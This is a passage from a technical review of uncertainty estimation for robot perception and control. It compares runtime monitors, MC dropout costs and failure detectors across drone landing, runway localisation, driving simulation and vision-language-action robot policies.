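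To reach 4 bits, Borras and colleagues spaced the 16 available levels for the standard deviations logarithmically. If each level is half the one above, the lowest is 0.00003. With even spacing from 0 to 1, the lowest level above zero would be 0.067, so a standard deviation of 0.01 would become zero and the weight would no longer vary between samples. They also replaced ReLU with a smoother function called SoftPlus, because with ReLU the two kinds of uncertainty were already mixed at 7 bits. Most existing image networks use ReLU, so they would need retraining after this change.

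For larger networks, there is evidence only down to 8 bits. Borras and colleagues describe a study by Lin and colleagues in which an 8-bit Gaussian ResNet-50 kept its accuracy and calibration on ImageNet while running up to 6.9 times faster on a server processor. If 4 bits also worked for a depth network, a Gaussian version of FastDepth would need 8 bits for each weight, four for the mean and four for the standard deviation. It would take up 4 megabytes, the same as the version on the 130-gram car and half of the camera's limit. The camera's accelerator would have to support 4-bit numbers, and at 28 images per second there would still be no time for a second sample.

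## Using uncertainty estimates in a robot's decisions

A better uncertainty estimate makes a robot safer only if the robot has a safer action to take when uncertainty is high, and enough time to take it. Landing drones and aircraft is a good test of this, because researchers have worked out what a safe landing requires, and a bad choice of landing site can kill people.

### Emergency landing in a city

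Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2021), in *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV*, considered a 7-kilogram drone that carries defibrillators over a city. If it can no longer navigate, it has to use its camera to find a landing site. A parachute makes hitting a pedestrian much less dangerous, but a drone that drifts onto a busy road can still cause a crash that kills several people, so the drone must avoid roads above all. For all but the lowest level of assurance, Guerin and colleagues also require a runtime monitor, a program that checks the neural network's output during flight.

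Their own monitor uses MC dropout. It runs ten passes, calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each pixel's road probability, and accepts the pixel only if

μ + 3σ ≤ 0.125

The limit is the probability that a random guess among eight categories is correct. A pixel with a mean of 0.05 passes if its standard deviation is 0.02, but fails if it is 0.03. The monitor applies the same test to parked and moving cars.

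Ten passes over a whole image took more than a minute on a workstation graphics card, so the ordinary network picks a candidate landing zone from the whole image and the monitor checks only a crop around it. Checking the crop took less than five seconds. The first results covered only two images. On a sunset photograph, the monitor flagged large areas of road that the network had missed, but it missed many others.

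*Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) followed this with measurements on 70 recorded images and on copies altered to imitate fog, motion blur and other problems. The drone ranks its candidate landing zones by hazard, and the monitor checks them in order until it accepts one. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone opens its parachute where it is.

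The simplest monitor reruns the network once on each candidate zone at the camera's full resolution, because the first pass uses a shrunken image. The second monitor, the class hierarchy, also rejects a zone if any pixel has a probability above 0.25 for both a safe and an unsafe category. The third monitor replaces the single full-resolution pass with ten MC dropout passes.

To measure the benefit, they used hand-labelled images to give each zone a hazard score. A zone containing any road, vehicle or building scores 1, and other zones score between 0 and 0.5. The safety gain is the average reduction in this score when the drone uses the monitor.

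| Monitor | Unsafe zones rejected: clear, fog | Safe zones rejected: clear, fog | Safety gain: clear, fog | Added time: clear, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full resolution | 82%, 66% | 11%, 20% | 0.144, 0.099 | 2.1 s, 0.5 s |
| With class hierarchy | 90%, 78% | 19%, 30% | 0.122, 0.091 | 2.5 s, 0.7 s |
| With MC dropout | 82%, 66% | 11%, 20% | 0.148, 0.099 | 34.5 s, 28.9 s |
| With both | 91%, 81% | 21%, 33% | 0.132, 0.067 | 36.4 s, 30.1 s |

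MC dropout took 16 times as long as the full-resolution check on clear images and made almost no difference. Its extra gain of 0.004 per image adds up to 0.28 over 70 images, less than the effect of moving the drone from an unsafe zone to a safe one in a single image. The network has only two dropout layers, which the team suggests may explain the small gain. This makes the experiment a weak test of MC dropout in general.

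The class hierarchy caught more of the unsafe zones but reduced the safety gain in both conditions. It also rejected more safe zones, which forced the drone to use a worse zone or its parachute. This effect can be large. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022), the full-resolution monitor rejected 80% of the unsafe candidates across all the clear and altered images, but removed only about a third of the hazard from the final choice of landing site.

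### Checking a runway against its known shape

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, estimate uncertainty without sampling. Their network locates the four corners of a runway in an image and predicts a standard deviation for each coordinate. The average error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, depending on the backbone, and the networks processed 30 to 60 images per second on a consumer laptop. The version they examined in detail was slightly overconfident, and raising its standard deviations by about 20% would have calibrated it on the validation images.

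Because the network can be wrong on unfamiliar images while predicting low uncertainty, they added a check adapted from satellite navigation, where receivers compare satellite signals to find a faulty one. The computer finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four corners, then calculates where the corners should appear from there. It squares each difference between these calculated locations and the network's predictions, divides it by the predicted variance, and adds up the results. A large total means no aircraft position and orientation fits all four corners well.

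The four corners give eight coordinates, and fitting the position and orientation uses six. If the predicted variances are correct, the total follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom and exceeds k with probability e^(−k/2). A threshold of 9.2 therefore rejects 1% of good images. If the true errors are 20% larger than predicted, the total is 1.44 times too large, and the same threshold rejects 4% of good images.

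In one image, the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The team imitated this mistake in the other images, and the check clearly separated the faulty predictions from the normal ones. The check is less effective when the errors at the four corners are correlated. If all four shift together, a different aircraft position may fit them almost perfectly, in which case the faulty prediction will pass. These tests used a dataset of runway images, not a flying aircraft.

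### What SafeLand can detect by comparing frames

In *SafeLand*, Gross, Greiner and colleagues (2026) tested a complete landing system on a real drone. A network on a Jetson AGX Orin labels every pixel from a downward-facing camera, and the software projects the labels onto a flat map of the ground. For each point on the map, the software multiplies the stored class probabilities by the new ones and rescales the products to sum to one. The updated map is a weighted average of this result, with weight 0.9, and the old map, with weight 0.1.

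Suppose the only possible classes are grass and road, and the network gives grass a probability of 80% in every frame. The map's probability for grass rises from 50% to 77%, then 91%, then 97%. If the network gives grass only 20% in the next frame, the map's probability falls only to 90%, so one bad frame has little effect.

The system has no separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty, but comparing frames lets it correct labels that flicker and detect people entering the landing zone. Like UfM*, it cannot detect an error that recurs in every frame. If the network labels an algae-covered pond as grass with 80% confidence in every frame, the map reaches 97% confidence just as quickly, because the update treats each frame as independent evidence. An epistemic estimate might catch this error, but only if it is high for such ponds. Gross and colleagues use a stricter rule for people, in which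 the map treats any predicted person as certain and keeps them there until the network predicts something else at that point.

In 60 flights, with up to three people deliberately getting in the way, the drone landed 57 times. It aborted the other three landings because of communication faults between its onboard computers. The network falsely detected people in two flights, which delayed the landings, but it never missed a person in the landing zone. Even if someone had entered the zone on every flight, 60 flights without a miss would be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 5%.

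The team also ran 200 simulations, and none had a failed landing. These used the simulator's correct labels, so they tested the landing decisions but not the network. The team reports no flights without the filter, so the filter's contribution to safety is unknown. The whole system processed 1.3 frames per second at 30 watts and 3.2 at full power.

### Sampling only when a cheap signal raises doubt

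A robot could calculate a cheap signal on every frame, such as the output of a variance head, and use MC dropout only when that signal is high. If 5% of frames trigger ten extra passes, the average is

1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 passes per frame

For the larger depth network on the Orin, this would reduce the energy from about 2,270 to 310 millijoules per image. But a triggered frame still needs 11 passes, so the deadline has to allow for the roughly 280 milliseconds they take. In fog, every frame might trigger the extra passes, which would raise the average to 11 until the fog cleared. A battery and cooling system designed for an average of 1.5 passes might be inadequate.

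This is less of a problem for a robot that can stop and wait than for a car in traffic or an aircraft on approach, which can't. SafeLand's drone hovers for up to five seconds when someone enters the landing zone, and its network alone can run 12 times per second, so there would be time for dozens of passes.

The scheme also misses errors when the low-compute signal indicates high confidence. Suppose the network is wrong on 100 of 1,000 frames, and the signal flags 50 frames, 30 of which are wrong. Even perfect sampling on the flagged frames would catch only those 30 errors. It could also clear the 20 false alarms, which may be worthwhile if each one makes a drone reject a safe landing zone.

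*Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Based Pervasive Systems* (2025) describes a different arrangement for recognising human activities from sensor data. The system runs the checks that need less computation first and MC dropout last, and treats an input as outside its scope if the MC dropout variance is high. MC dropout can then catch errors that the earlier checks missed. But every input that gets through those checks needs the extra forward passes, so a robot would save little computation in familiar surroundings.

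Sampling can also miss the same confident errors as the signal that takes less compute. *SECURE-AI* (2026) tested MC dropout with 20 passes on a network that detects coughs. The average entropy was 0.45 for wrong answers and 0.57 for right ones, whereas a useful warning needs higher entropy for wrong answers. On one dataset, keeping only the least uncertain half of the predictions reduced accuracy by 17.8 percentage points.

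The emergency-landing system has a better trigger for this purpose. It checks whichever zone the drone is about to choose, even if the network is confident. This suits a robot that makes a few important decisions, but a robot that steers continuously would need the check on almost every frame.

### Large policies that are already slow

The movement-generating network π0.5, used in the earlier batching experiment, is a vision-language-action model. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) timed several of these models on a Jetson AGX Thor. The median times were 77 milliseconds for X-VLA, 191 for SmolVLA, 250 for OpenVLA-OFT and 405 for π0.5. Results vary widely between tests. In the batching experiment, π0.5 took 127 milliseconds on the same module, and *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) gives 53 milliseconds for the related model π0, though that figure may be calculated rather than measured.

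In the first of these tests, each pass of π0.5 produced 50 movements, so the robot could keep moving while it calculated the next set. A warning that needs several passes could still come too late, since 11 separate passes at 405 milliseconds each would take 4.5 seconds. *LM-X* (2026) reports that on seven real-world tasks, its uncertainty alarm came an average of 1.54 seconds before failure, with a threshold that also gave false alarms on 10% of successful attempts.

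Sampling only the movements takes much less time. In *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026), the backbone took 183 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, while the heads that sample trajectories and choose how many steps to execute took 2 milliseconds. But a policy may produce different movements simply because there are several good ways to do the task.

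Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, point out that MC dropout does not directly suit such models if they were trained without dropout. They instead make small random changes to the weights of π0.5 and measure how much its movements change. In 6,000 simulated attempts with altered objects and scenes, the average chance that a failed attempt had a higher uncertainty score than a successful one was 87% with five versions of the model and 85% with two. Sampling five sets of movements from the unchanged model gave 81%.

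They also tested the method on a real robot arm, which had learned to pick up a green cup and now had to pick up a black one. As a warning signal, the changed weights scored 86%, while a small network that measured how unfamiliar the policy's features were scored 95% and needed less computation. This ranking comes from only 50 attempts on one arm, with one kind of change.

In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) compared monitors on six real-world tasks. Those using 32 samples were too slow to run in real time, so the team applied them to recordings. The team's own monitor measures how far the last layer's features are from the training data and how much successive plans differ where they overlap. It often matched or beat the slower ones, though not on every task. The team warns that the delay from a slow monitor can itself disturb the robot's movements and put it in unfamiliar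 situations.

In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) tested something close to selective triggering. They measured uncertainty by how far SmolVLA's features for a starting scene were from those of its training examples, and handed the most uncertain attempts to a stronger policy. Measuring this distance took up to 50 times less computation than comparing two separately trained policies. SmolVLA could keep 26% of the attempts while the overall success rate stayed within two percentage points of using the stronger policy every time, compared with 21% when uncertainty was measured with the best score based on comparing two policies.

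Most of this benefit came from recognising tasks with few or no training examples. Just counting the examples for each task let SmolVLA keep 32% of the attempts. Choosing between attempts at the same task was much harder. The best method scored 0.11 on a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect hindsight scores 1. All of these tests were simulations.

### Recorded data and moving robots

In a test on recorded data, a warning cannot change what happens next. If a warning makes a real robot brake, the images that follow are different, and a false alarm may affect the rest of the journey. A closed-loop test includes these effects because the robot responds to the warnings.

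Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues tested a monitor in 53 simulated drives in which a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The monitor stops the car when the image has too little contrast or when a detected object appears too suddenly to be plausible. It caught about three-quarters of the detector's errors when judged frame by frame, with false alarms on 6.5% of frames. But when it controlled the brakes, it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced the car's driving time by 80%.

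Each false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the drive. Even if only 1% of frames gave a false alarm, each independently, a 220-frame drive would have an 89% chance of at least one. Tests on recorded data can also leave out the effects of delay. In the emergency-landing study, MC dropout's extra half-minute did not reduce its measured safety gain, because the score compared only the landing zones.

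| Study | Test | What the warning controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency-landing monitors | Recorded images | The choice of zone in each image |
| Valentin and colleagues | Runway images with artificial errors | Nothing |
| Lee and Har, real arm | Recorded attempts | Nothing |
| Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues | Driving simulation | The brakes of a simulated car |
| Gross and colleagues | 60 real flights | A drone's landing |

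Of these studies, SafeLand provides the strongest evidence of safe behaviour, but it uses neither MC dropout nor a Bayesian neural network. UfM* ran on the miniature car, which shows that the calculation fits onboard but not that it prevents collisions. None of these studies shows that sampling made a moving robot safer.

A direct test would run the same robot along the same routes with no warnings, with warnings from a single-pass method, and with warnings from MC dropout, and count collisions and completed journeys. It should also include a run with random warnings at the same rate, because a robot that stops more often will usually hit fewer things even if its warnings are useless.
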